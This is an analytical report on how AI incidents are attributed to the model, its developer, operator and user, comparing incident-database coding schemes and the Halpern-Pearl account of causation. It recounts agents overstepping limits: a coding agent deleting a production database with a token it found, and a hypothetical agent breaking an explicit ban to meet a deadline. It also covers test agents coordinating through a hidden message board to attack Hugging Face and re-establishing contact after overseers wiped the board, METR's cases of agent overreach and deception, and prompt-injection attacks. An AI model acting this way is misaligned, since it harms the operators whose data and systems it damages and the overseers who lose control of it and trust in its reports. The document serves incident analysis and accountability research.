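# Who acted? Attributing AI incidents to the system, its developer or its operator

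## The parties to an AI incident and the three questions about them

An AI incident is an event in which the use or testing of an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Afterwards, someone usually has to decide how far the harm came from the system itself, from the company that trained it, and from the people who ran it or told it what to do. Keepers of incident databases, company investigators, regulators and courts all make this decision, but they follow different rules. The decision was seldom hard when AI systems mostly wrote text for a person to read, because that person chose whether to act on it. It has become harder because companies now connect the same models to email accounts, databases and web browsers and let them act.

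A system of this kind is an agent, which is a model connected to tools that pursues a task over many steps without a human choosing each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. The model writes a request, such as a command to open a file. The scaffolding carries out the command and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses the updated conversation to write its next request. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, points out that some of these requests have effects that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

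### What shapes an agent's behaviour

Developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The model carries the resulting dispositions into every later use. Developers do not write these dispositions line by line, and they do not always get the ones they wanted. A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes, and then behave differently in a new situation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

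The operator is whoever runs the system and sets its permissions. The operator adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every task. A new system prompt can change the model's behaviour without new training. Ezell and colleagues note that in May 2025 a modified system prompt led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The operator also decides which accounts, files and credentials the agent can reach. Withholding a credential doesn't depend on the model following instructions, as a system prompt does, and it keeps the credential out of the agent's reach unless the agent finds a security flaw.

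The user then sets a task, often leaving much unsaid. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the system to clean up their desktop and loses every file on it.

While it works, the agent also takes in web pages, emails, error messages and documents, which enter the same conversation as the user's instructions. Developers therefore try to train models to rank text by its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025, which the company has since reorganised, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of its customers and users, and gives the output of tools no authority. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly says that instructions inside a document or a search result count as information, and that Claude need not obey them. Training makes models likely to follow such a ranking but doesn't guarantee it.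 In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this gap by hiding commands in text that an agent will read.

Text written by other agents can also steer an agent, even when no human has read it yet. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another inside OpenAI's infrastructure. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 70,000 messages in one week. Agents began picking up tasks from one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's researchers wiped the board without knowing it existed, while dealing with a server outage, and that the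 agents found another way to communicate within two days.

### The parties

Each of these influences comes from somebody. The developer trained the model, the operator runs the system and sets its permissions, and the user gives it the task. An outsider has no role in this arrangement but can still influence the system, for instance through a planted email. The model is also on the list because an investigator may have to explain why it produced one action when others were available, though including it does not make it a party in the legal sense.

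These terms have other meanings in documents that an investigator is likely to read. OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer who builds an application on its models, whom this report would usually call an operator. The European Commission's *Article 3* page for the AI Act defines a "provider" as a body that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" as a body that uses a system under its own authority. The Act's term "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors. Its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private person who runs an agent at home is not a deployer under the Act, though this report counts them as an operator. Anthropic's use of "operator" is the closest to this report's. It means the companies and individuals who access Claude through its API, and who take on responsibility for appropriate use on their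 platforms by accepting Anthropic's usage policies.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had trained the models, ran the agents and set them their test. In other incidents, the roles are split between companies. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. Anthropic had trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and another company makes Cursor, the coding tool that ran it. Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS had put the agent to work. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) wrongly described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", which attributes the tool maker's part in the incident to the model's developer.

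### Cause, intention and answerability

One can ask three questions about any party to an AI incident: whether it caused the event, whether it intended the event, and whether it is accountable for the event. News reports tend to conflate these questions.

The question of cause is about what made a difference to the outcome. Several parties can each have caused one event, and the law has formal tests for sorting them. The question of intention is about what somebody was aiming at. In this field, an AI system is said to intend an outcome if it chose its action because the action would bring that outcome about. This functional sense implies nothing about consciousness, which is useful because it is easy to talk about agents as if they were people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told PBS that we lack an everyday vocabulary for such events that avoids this. Answerability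 depends on duties. An employer may have to pay for damage that an employee did, even though the employer neither wanted the damage nor was present.

Tuquero's article on the Hugging Face attack mixes the three questions. Its headline describes agents hacking "without any input from humans", which is a claim about cause. In the text, they "conspired", which is about intention, and were "the culprit", which is about blame. Yet the article also reports that OpenAI set the agents their test, lowered the models' safeguards against cyberattacks for it, and took days to realise that its agents were responsible. The agents may still have chosen the attack themselves, but these human inputs matter a great deal in deciding who should answer for it.

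The three questions are easier to separate in a smaller case from the same summer. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man's request, the missing check in the booking system and the assistant's choice of means all contributed to the removal. The published accounts give no sign that the man wanted anyone to lose a place. Knowing what caused the removal and what the man wanted does not settle whether he, the assistant's maker or the owner of the booking system owes the stranger anything.

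How much people blame each party also depends on which parties the account includes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants rated the human user lower when the researchers added a developer to the chain of events, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A news report that leaves out the developer may therefore make the user look worse, even if everything it says about the user is true.

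### One deletion, five histories

Suppose a firm that sells garden machinery runs a coding agent built on a model that another company trained. The firm's IT department wrote the system prompt and issued the agent's credentials, and an employee sets its tasks. One day the agent sends a command that deletes 60,000 customer records. This could have come about in five different ways.

In the first case, the employee has quarrelled with the firm and orders the deletion. The order caused the loss, and the employee intended it. (Had the employee mistaken the records for an old copy, the order would have caused the same loss without any intention to harm.) The agent also intended the deletion, in the functional sense, but only as the task it had been given. The employee is the first to answer for the loss. How much responsibility the developer bears depends partly on the user. *Operational Agency*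 (2026), a legal paper on tracing fault through AI systems, contrasts naive and sophisticated users. If the user is naive, scrutiny turns to the developer's defective design, but a sophisticated user's malicious prompt can displace the developer's negligence as the legal cause. Even then, the developer may remain liable in part for having built a tool so easy to exploit.

Or the employee asks only for a summary of the day's support messages, and one message, from a stranger, contains a line telling any AI system to empty the customer table. The stranger intended the loss, and nobody in the firm did. The causes now include the planted line, the agent's failure to treat it as information rather than an instruction, and the firm's decision to let an agent that reads strangers' messages delete records. The stranger ought to answer for the loss but may be impossible to find, in which case the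 customers will turn to the firm, and the firm perhaps to the developer. A similar attack hit Cline, an AI coding assistant, in early 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could trigger one of Cline's automated workflows by opening an issue, and that the workflow did not properly check the issue's title for hostile text. The attack that began there gave a rogue copy of OpenClaw, an AI agent, full system access on thousands of machines.

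In a version of the case without the stranger, the agent is cleaning up a test database and enters the live database's name by mistake. The command would have failed if the agent's credential had covered only the test database, but the IT department had issued one that gave access to everything. The agent meant to delete something else, and no one intended this loss, which required both the agent's mistake and the broad credential. The firm is the most likely to be held responsible, because it could have prevented the damage cheaply. A Russian news report, Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes Claude Opus 5 confusing a live environment with a test one in this way. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov drew a lesson about the harm that unlimited access rights can cause.

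An agent can also delete the table it meant to delete and still be wrong. The employee writes "clear out the old customer list before the import", meaning the closed accounts, but the agent deletes the whole list, believing (functionally speaking) that the employee wanted it gone. The vague wording and the model's reading of it caused the loss together. Responsibility is less clear here than in any of the other histories. The employee could have written more carefully, the IT department could have required a confirmation, and the developer could have trained the model to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* supports the complaint against the developer, since it instructs the model to err on the side of caution when a user's goals are unclear and a misunderstanding would do irreversible harm.

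In the fifth history, the system prompt forbids deleting customer records without written approval, and the task is to get a failing import to run by five o'clock. The old records conflict with the new ones. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, the agent restates the ban, notes that approval would not arrive before tomorrow, and decides to empty the table. The agent intended the deletion as a means of finishing the task, and no human intended it. One of the causes is a disposition to put completion above a stated limit, which isn't needed to explain any of the other histories. A person or a company must still answer for the loss, because an agent cannot pay damages. The firm will say that it gave the right instruction, and the developer will say that the firm handed over the credential.

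### Why the crossed limit worries people

Engineers already have remedies for the first four histories. They limit each credential to what the task requires (least privilege), filter hostile input, keep backups elsewhere and require confirmation before irreversible steps. Lawyers have dealt with the disloyal employee, the intruder, the careless manager and the ambiguous order in cases that didn't involve AI. Ezell and colleagues also based their scheme for analysing agent incidents on experience from outside AI, including the way aviation investigators trace an accident from an unsafe act back to the organisation behind it.

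Many of these remedies assume that an agent that understands a limit will stay within it. An agent that crosses limits to finish a task may treat the next safeguard as another obstacle. Greater capability should make slips and misreadings rarer, but it makes this problem worse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point to Tuquero: as agents get better at pursuing their objectives, the harm grows. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats unreliable systems and loss of control as separate risks. Loss of control means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, the report says this is more likely where systems have goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. The garden firm's loss is the same in every history, but only the history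 in which the agent crosses a limit it understood gives direct evidence of such a conflict.

This evidence is modest. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible. Incidents that look alike can also have different causes. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* traced an incident at Meta to a misconfigured test environment, not to a model breaking out on its own. Marcus attributed much of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's weak monitoring.

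Real records rarely show conclusively which history took place. At PocketOS, the agent hit a credential mismatch and sent Railway a single command that deleted the database and its backups within nine seconds. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the agent's instructions ruled out destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. According to the firm's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Euronews (2026), the agent afterwards wrote "you never asked me to delete anything" and said that it had decided on the deletion by itself. This resembles the crossed limit. But Futurism reported that the agent also wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation on how storage volumes behave across environments, which suggests a slip, and the fact that one command could delete the backups along with the database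 suggests excessive permissions. Crane blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards for them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task" and, a few lines later, to the agent's "autonomous decision". Read strictly, the first phrase describes a misread task, while the second is closer to a crossed limit.

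## How incident databases record who acted

Most researchers who study AI incidents never see an agent's logs. They work from public databases, in which an editor or a language model has reduced each event to a few fields. The main coding schemes differ on whose act the PocketOS deletion was, and some have no field for who acted. The case is a useful test because PocketOS's founder and Railway both published accounts of it, so researchers can compare the codes with better evidence than press reports.

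### The deletion, as PocketOS and Railway described it

Crane, the firm's founder, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026 the agent was doing a routine task in the firm's staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it hit the credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage volumes, which he says the firm did not know. The agent used it to send the deletion command, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

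The agent told Crane it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It quoted a rule against destructive commands, but the rule was about "git", a version-control tool. Deleting a volume through Railway isn't a git command, so the rule covered the deletion more in spirit than in wording.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. He agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it chose deletion as a step towards fixing something else. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project and environment. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers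 rebuild bookings from payment records, but Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard.

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and a bad backup design, and put off the question of the model's own part. Others blamed PocketOS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss in part to a decision to give an agent access to production code. By Crane's account, nobody knowingly made that decision, because the agent found the credentials in a file.

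### Entity, timing and intent

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection that relies largely on press coverage. Its record of the case, *Incident 1469*, lists Cursor, Anysphere (the company behind Cursor) and Anthropic as the alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. The harmed parties listed are PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses. The record does not list Railway as a party, although it names Railway's API as one of the implicated systems.

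The codes below the parties come from the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers have described in earlier frameworks. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines the taxonomy's three fields.

Entity is the party that "is presented as the main cause of the risk". The value "AI" means the risk arises from the system's own decisions or actions. "Human" covers actions such as choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously or using it improperly. "Other" is for cases where the main cause is neither, or is ambiguous.

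Timing is "pre-deployment" if the risk arises before developers have finished the system and put it into use, and "post-deployment" if it arises once end users are using the system. "Other" covers risks with no clearly defined time.

A risk is "intentional" if its outcome was expected "from pursuing a goal" and "unintentional" if the outcome was unexpected, such as when a system picks up a bias from incomplete training data. Risks whose intent is not clearly specified are classed as "other".

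The codes for PocketOS are AI, post-deployment and unintentional. The phrase "is presented as" suits a scheme designed to sort risks described in documents, but because of it, coders who apply the scheme to an incident will tend to follow the framing of the press reports.

The definition of intent does not specify whose goal counts. In its example of an intentional risk, a system that somebody "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", the goal is the programmer's. But a system can also pursue a goal, in the functional sense, that no programmer had, and a coder could enter "AI" and "intentional" for that too. In July 2026 the database's page for the scheme listed 988 coded incidents. Of these, 699 were attributed to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to other entities, while 416 were coded as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as other. Even if all 289 incidents outside the AI group were intentional,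 at least 127 would have to be both intentional and attributed to AI. The totals do not separate incidents that involved a designer's goal from any that involved a system's own.

The intent field allows only one value, which also makes the PocketOS incident hard to record. If the agent's explanation is accurate, it expected to delete a volume but not to lose live data, so "unintentional" describes the loss but not the deletion.

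The repository also sorts risks by subject. The database put PocketOS in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably. The alternative was 7.1, which covers systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals. The July page listed 261 incidents in domain 7, on system safety and failures. Of these, 253 were in 7.3, leaving at most eight for 7.1 and the domain's other subdomains combined. Many of the incidents predate today's agents, so a low number for 7.1 is unsurprising.

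### The current split, and the classifier that produces it

In the MIT AI Risk Repository's own tracker of the same database, about half of all reported incidents are coded "intentional". The database's page gives 42 per cent intentional and 57 per cent unintentional, but it covers only 988 incidents, well short of the full collection, in which PocketOS is number 1469. The difference fits the trend that the Repository reports from 2021 to 2025, when the proportion of intentional incidents rose every year, as did the proportion attributed to humans. Over the same years, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of those reported. The rise in intentional incidents therefore seems to come mostly from people using AI to deceive other people, and it is poor evidence about what agents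 aim at.

A large language model assigns these codes in a pipeline that Arcola AI built and runs. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described an early version that called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model read the press reports, summarised the incident and assigned the causal and domain codes, including the intent code. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from structured information alone, because Mylius had found that commentary in the reports contributed to misclassifications. The model therefore still had access to that commentary when it assigned the intent code. The classifier coded the PocketOS incident as "unintentional", although one of the three attached press reports has "goes rogue" in its headline and another quotes the agent's confession.

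According to the repository, the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not yet been published. Mylius's spot checks suggested that around 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Neither source gives an error rate for intent.

Machine coding also produces plainer mistakes. The OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS, whose summary is labelled "AI generated", lists real estate as an affected industry, perhaps because rentals came up repeatedly in the source material. The entry has labels for the harm, the industry and the system's task, but none for whose act the deletion was.

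### Harms, mechanisms and technical failures

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built a scheme for coding AI incidents that centres on harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, an AI harm must have four elements: an AI system, an entity that suffered, the harmful event or issue it suffered, and a direct link between that harm and the results of the system's behaviour. The definition does not require intent. Two CSET annotators code each incident independently, and colleagues then review their work. The annotators also record the system's autonomy on three levels. At level 1 the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight, at level 2 a human watches and can override it in real time, and at level 3 it only makes suggestions that a human chooses to follow.

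CSET's annotations don't cover PocketOS, but the elements are easy to fill in. The firm and its customers lost the use of their records because an AI agent sent a command. The autonomy level was probably 1, although Crane doesn't mention whether anybody was watching. The deletion took a single command, so even a person watching would have had little chance to stop it.

Later CSET work also classifies harm by intent. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and tested them on a random sample of 200. The three intentional mechanisms differ in who means harm. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, usually one that its users share. In misuse, only the user or operator means harm. In attacks on AI systems, the attacker does. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failures (errors, malfunctions and biased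 output), failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used.

Only human intentions count in this scheme. The PocketOS incident is an AI failure, a category for behaviour that the developer, deployer and user generally did not expect. The classification would be the same whether the agent had misjudged the volume or had knowingly broken a rule. Hoffmann acknowledges that the division is rough. She calls intentionality a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

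Engineers may get more from the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives three of its fields: known AI goal, known AI technology and known AI technical failure. According to a French description on the database's *MIT* page, the taxonomy relates the goals of the system's deployment to its methods and likely failures, so "AI goal" means the purpose for which somebody deployed the system, not what the system itself was after. For PocketOS, a coder might enter software development, a language model, and a destructive action based on an unchecked assumption. That is a fair diagnosis of the fault, but none of the three fields can record that nobody had authorised the deletion.

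### Sorting deployers from providers

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether companies had warned investors of the risks seen in AI incidents, so they had to identify the company behind each incident. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to US securities filings. Their coders relied on the articles about each incident and disregarded the databases' deployer fields. In one case, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into resetting Instagram passwords, and the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers.

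"Deployer" and "provider" have the same meanings here as in the EU's AI Act. The coders also look for an upstream provider, which supplies the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. For each position, they record whether the articles name the party, describe it without naming it, or leave it unknown. They must support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the record or its articles.

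Under these rules, PocketOS is the deployer and Anysphere is the provider. Anthropic is the upstream provider if the model counts as the component that failed. This improves on the AI Incident Database, which lists both Anysphere and Anthropic as developers. Railway arguably still fits none of the roles, because it supplied the storage rather than part of the AI system.

Here too, language models coded the incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 coded all of them, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 recoded a tenth. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders, corrected for chance, and is 1 when they agree completely. Kappa between Opus and a human coder was 0.92 on 100 incidents. The two models agreed more on providers (0.86 to 0.92) than on deployers (0.66 to 0.84), so it seems easier to establish who made a system than who was running it.

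The study's codebook rewords subdomain 7.1 as "the system acting against its operators' or users' intent in pursuit of an objective", which is close to what Crane and Abdelwahab described. But its rule for close calls assigns wrong actions to 7.3, with "an agent deleting files" as one example. The rule makes coders more consistent by deciding in advance a question that is open in the PocketOS case.

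### Overreach and deception

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, records what agents did in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR assembled it for a report on risks in February and March 2026. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the number as 44.

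METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Both were present in 25 of the incidents. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents routinely overreached or deceived to finish hard tasks or to seem to have finished them.

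The incidents come from a narrow range of sources. METR found 18 in its own capability tests, took 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports a developer publishes with a new model) and three from an OpenAI blog post, and received two anonymously from companies. It chose its own 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. The counts therefore do not measure how often agents misbehave, or which developer's agents misbehave most. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the incidents within each tier, including seven from its own system card.

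The PocketOS incident is not in the collection. It would probably score for overreach, since METR's examples include acquiring or using resources that the agent was not meant to have, and the agent used a token created for web domains. It is unclear whether the agent did so "knowingly". Its later explanation suggests that it knew nobody had requested a deletion but did not know what the deletion would destroy, and neither company's account includes its chain of thought. The deception score would be low, because the agent admitted what it had done when Crane asked.

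The MIT codes are the only entries in the table that a database has assigned. The others come from applying each scheme's rules to the two companies' accounts.

| Scheme | PocketOS deletion | Whose intent it records | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Unspecified | The agent's choice as the main cause | The intended deletion behind the unintended loss; the token |
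| CSET harm taxonomy | AI harm, probably autonomy level 1 | Nobody's | The victims and the link to the agent's behaviour | The reason for the deletion |
| CSET's six mechanisms | AI failure | The developer's, user's or attacker's | The absence of any human wish to do harm | The difference between a slip and a broken rule |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Software development; language model; unchecked assumption | The purpose of the deployment | The technical fault | The lack of authorisation |
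| Deployer and provider rules | PocketOS deployed, Anysphere provided, Anthropic supplied the model | A human misuser's | The split between tool maker and model maker | Railway's part; the agent's aim |
| Overreach and deception scores | Some overreach, little or no deception | The agent's, compared with the user's | The limits and what the agent knew of them | The broad token and the missing confirmation step |

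### Are coarse fields good enough?

There are good reasons to keep the fields coarse. Press reports often lack detail. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named deployer or provider for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use in their data, and companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the matched incidents themselves. A report that doesn't name the company is unlikely to show what an agent was aiming at, so more detailed fields would mostly hold blanks or guesses. Hoffmann defends her two-way division as a practical way to tell which actors an intervention should target. Outsiders seldom know enough about companies' internal decisions to judge borderline cases with certainty. A few broad categories also let researchers compare incidents from different years, and Mylius points out that an automated tool can recode old records when somebody devises a better scheme.

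Broad risk categories can change a study's findings. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often companies' filings never disclosed the type of risk behind an incident, either before or after it. With 24 risk types, the figure was 98 per cent for harms to the information environment, democratic processes and the distribution of power. When they merged the types into seven domains, the figure for the same incidents and filings fell to 58 per cent, because these harms now shared categories with risks that companies do disclose.

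Something similar can happen to an agent's goals. If the garden machinery firm's agent enters the live database's name by mistake, the MIT codes are "AI" and "unintentional". But the agent might instead empty the table to meet the deadline, after restating the ban on doing so. A coder who considers only what the humans wanted will enter the same codes as for the mistake. A coder who considers what the agent was pursuing will enter "intentional", the same code as for a product that somebody built to cheat. Either way, the codes don't distinguish the event from a very different kind. The entity field has a related problem because it records only one main cause. If the coder enters "AI", the record omits the IT department's mistake in issuing a credential for everything.

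I think the case against is stronger for incidents involving agents, even though the information is often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues already let their coders enter "unknown" when no quotation supports a label, and a database could do the same for intent. Hoffmann suggests that future work break intentionality down further. A database could do this by coding the act and its outcome separately and naming the party whose goal each one served. For PocketOS, it would then record that the agent intended the deletion and that nobody intended the loss of live data, with a note that the first entry relies on the agent's own explanation.

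## What it means to say that a party caused the harm

A coder filling in the MIT taxonomy's entity field has to choose one main cause, but a harmful event usually has several. Courts first ask which factors made a difference to the outcome, and then which of those are closely enough connected with the harm to support liability. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked mostly on the first question, because the obvious test for it fails in some simple cases.

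### But-for causes

A factor is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Lawyers also call this "cause in fact". In *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court described it as one of two things an injured person must prove to establish causation in a negligence claim.

Take the garden machinery firm's agent that empties the customer table to meet a five o'clock deadline, although its system prompt forbids this without written approval. Let O stand for the open permissions that the IT department gave the agent, D for the model's disposition to work around obstacles, and U for the employee's task, which was impossible to finish in time within the rules. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The loss of the table, H, required all three:

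H = O ∧ D ∧ U

The symbol ∧ means "and", so changing any one of the three to 0 saves the records. With a narrower credential, the command would have failed. A model without the disposition would have reported that the import had to wait, and with a later deadline the agent could have waited for approval. O, D and U are therefore all but-for causes. O came from the operator, D from the developer and U from the user. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, likewise counts both lightning and an arsonist's dropped match as causes of a forest fire that occurs only if both happen.

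At PocketOS, the token, the missing confirmation step and the agent's wrong guess were all but-for causes, because the records would have survived if any one of them had been different. Everyone who assigned blame could therefore point to a real cause. The records would also have survived if the firm had never bought the agent, or had kept its customer list on paper.

### A second agent in reserve

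Suppose the firm also runs a backup agent, built on another company's model. It has the same credential and disposition, and it takes over the import if the first agent has not emptied the table by 4:50. The first agent empties it at 4:30, so the backup never acts. If the first agent had not sent its command, the backup would have sent the same one, and the table would still have been empty at 5:00.

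The first agent's command and its model's disposition are no longer but-for causes of the loss. The credential and the impossible task still are, because both agents needed them. By this test, the IT department and the employee caused the loss, but the agent that deleted the records did not.

Philosophers call this problem pre-emption. In the standard example, which Halpern also uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, yet almost everyone would say she broke it.

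Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 to deal with such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. An investigator who uses it first writes the event as a set of equations. Let A be 1 if the first agent sends the command, B be 1 if the backup sends it, and E be 1 if the backup's model has the disposition to work around obstacles. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not":

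A = O ∧ D ∧ U

B = O ∧ E ∧ U ∧ ¬A

H = A ∨ B

In the story, every variable is 1 except B, which is 0. To test a change, the investigator replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and works out the others again. Under the 2015 definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, where X may be one variable or several:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happened.
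- AC2: There is another value, x′, and a set of other variables, W (which may be empty), such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while everything in W kept its actual value.
- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous. No smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The first agent's command meets all three conditions. The command and the loss both happened, which satisfies AC1. For AC2, the investigator holds B at 0, its actual value, because the backup sent nothing. If A then changes to 0, nobody sends the command and the table survives. A is a single variable, so it also satisfies AC3. D is a cause too, because changing it to 0 while B stays at 0 also saves the table. E is not a cause, because the first agent would have emptied the table whatever the backup's disposition was, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that.

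If both agents had run on the same model, D would have appeared in both equations and remained a but-for cause, even though the first agent's command was not one. A developer therefore can't deny but-for causation by pointing to another copy of its model that was about to do the same thing.

The restriction to actual values in AC2 is Halpern's change of 2015. The 2001 version let an investigator set the other variables to values they never had, subject to a further condition, and this produced some odd causes. Suppose the IT department gives one agent a credential that it never uses, and another agent deletes the table with a credential of its own. An investigator could imagine the idle agent using its credential and the other agent doing nothing. In that imagined case the unused credential decides the outcome, so the 2001 definition made issuing it a cause of the actual loss. The 2005 and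 2015 versions do not. (Halpern's example, which he takes from Hopkins and Pearl, has a man who loads a gun that nobody fires.)

If both agents had sent the command at the same instant, the 2015 definition would count the two commands together as the cause, and each command as only part of it. The Hugging Face attack may be a similar case, since removing any one of the many agents involved would probably have changed little. But Halpern shows that adding variables for how the outcome came about can turn part of a cause into a cause, so the verdict can depend on how much detail the investigator includes in the model.

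Judgements about what is normal also affect what counts as a cause. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argued that the equations alone are not enough to define causality, and combined them with a theory of defaults. In a later version, by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, a comparison counts only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as what happened. The garden firm's credential is therefore not a cause if "normal" means what most firms do and most firms issue broad credentials, but it is still a cause if "normal" means what a competent IT department should do.

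Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the most one can show is that it is useful. His definition does have some support from legal theory. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Halpern showed that a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

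### How courts narrow the field

The definition makes the first agent a cause again, but the credential, the disposition and the task also remain causes, and the definition doesn't rank them. Courts narrow the list of causes with a second requirement, proximate cause, which in most American states depends on whether the harm was foreseeable.

In the *Garcia* case, a drunken passenger was punching a Denver cab driver when Jose Garcia, who had been waiting for a cab, told him to stop. The passenger beat Garcia, stole the cab and ran him over with it. The cab company had not installed a partition or interior cameras. A jury awarded Garcia about $1.6 million and put 45 per cent of the fault on the company and 55 per cent on the attacker. An appeal court ruled that the theft of the cab and its use as a weapon were superseding causes, meaning later acts that break the causal link between the earlier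 carelessness and the harm. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed and reinstated the verdict.

Under the court's rule, a later act usually does not relieve an earlier careless party of liability if the act was reasonably foreseeable, even if it was a crime. The careless party need not have foreseen the exact injury or exactly how it came about. The jury normally decides whether an act was foreseeable, and judges should decide it themselves only in the clearest cases.

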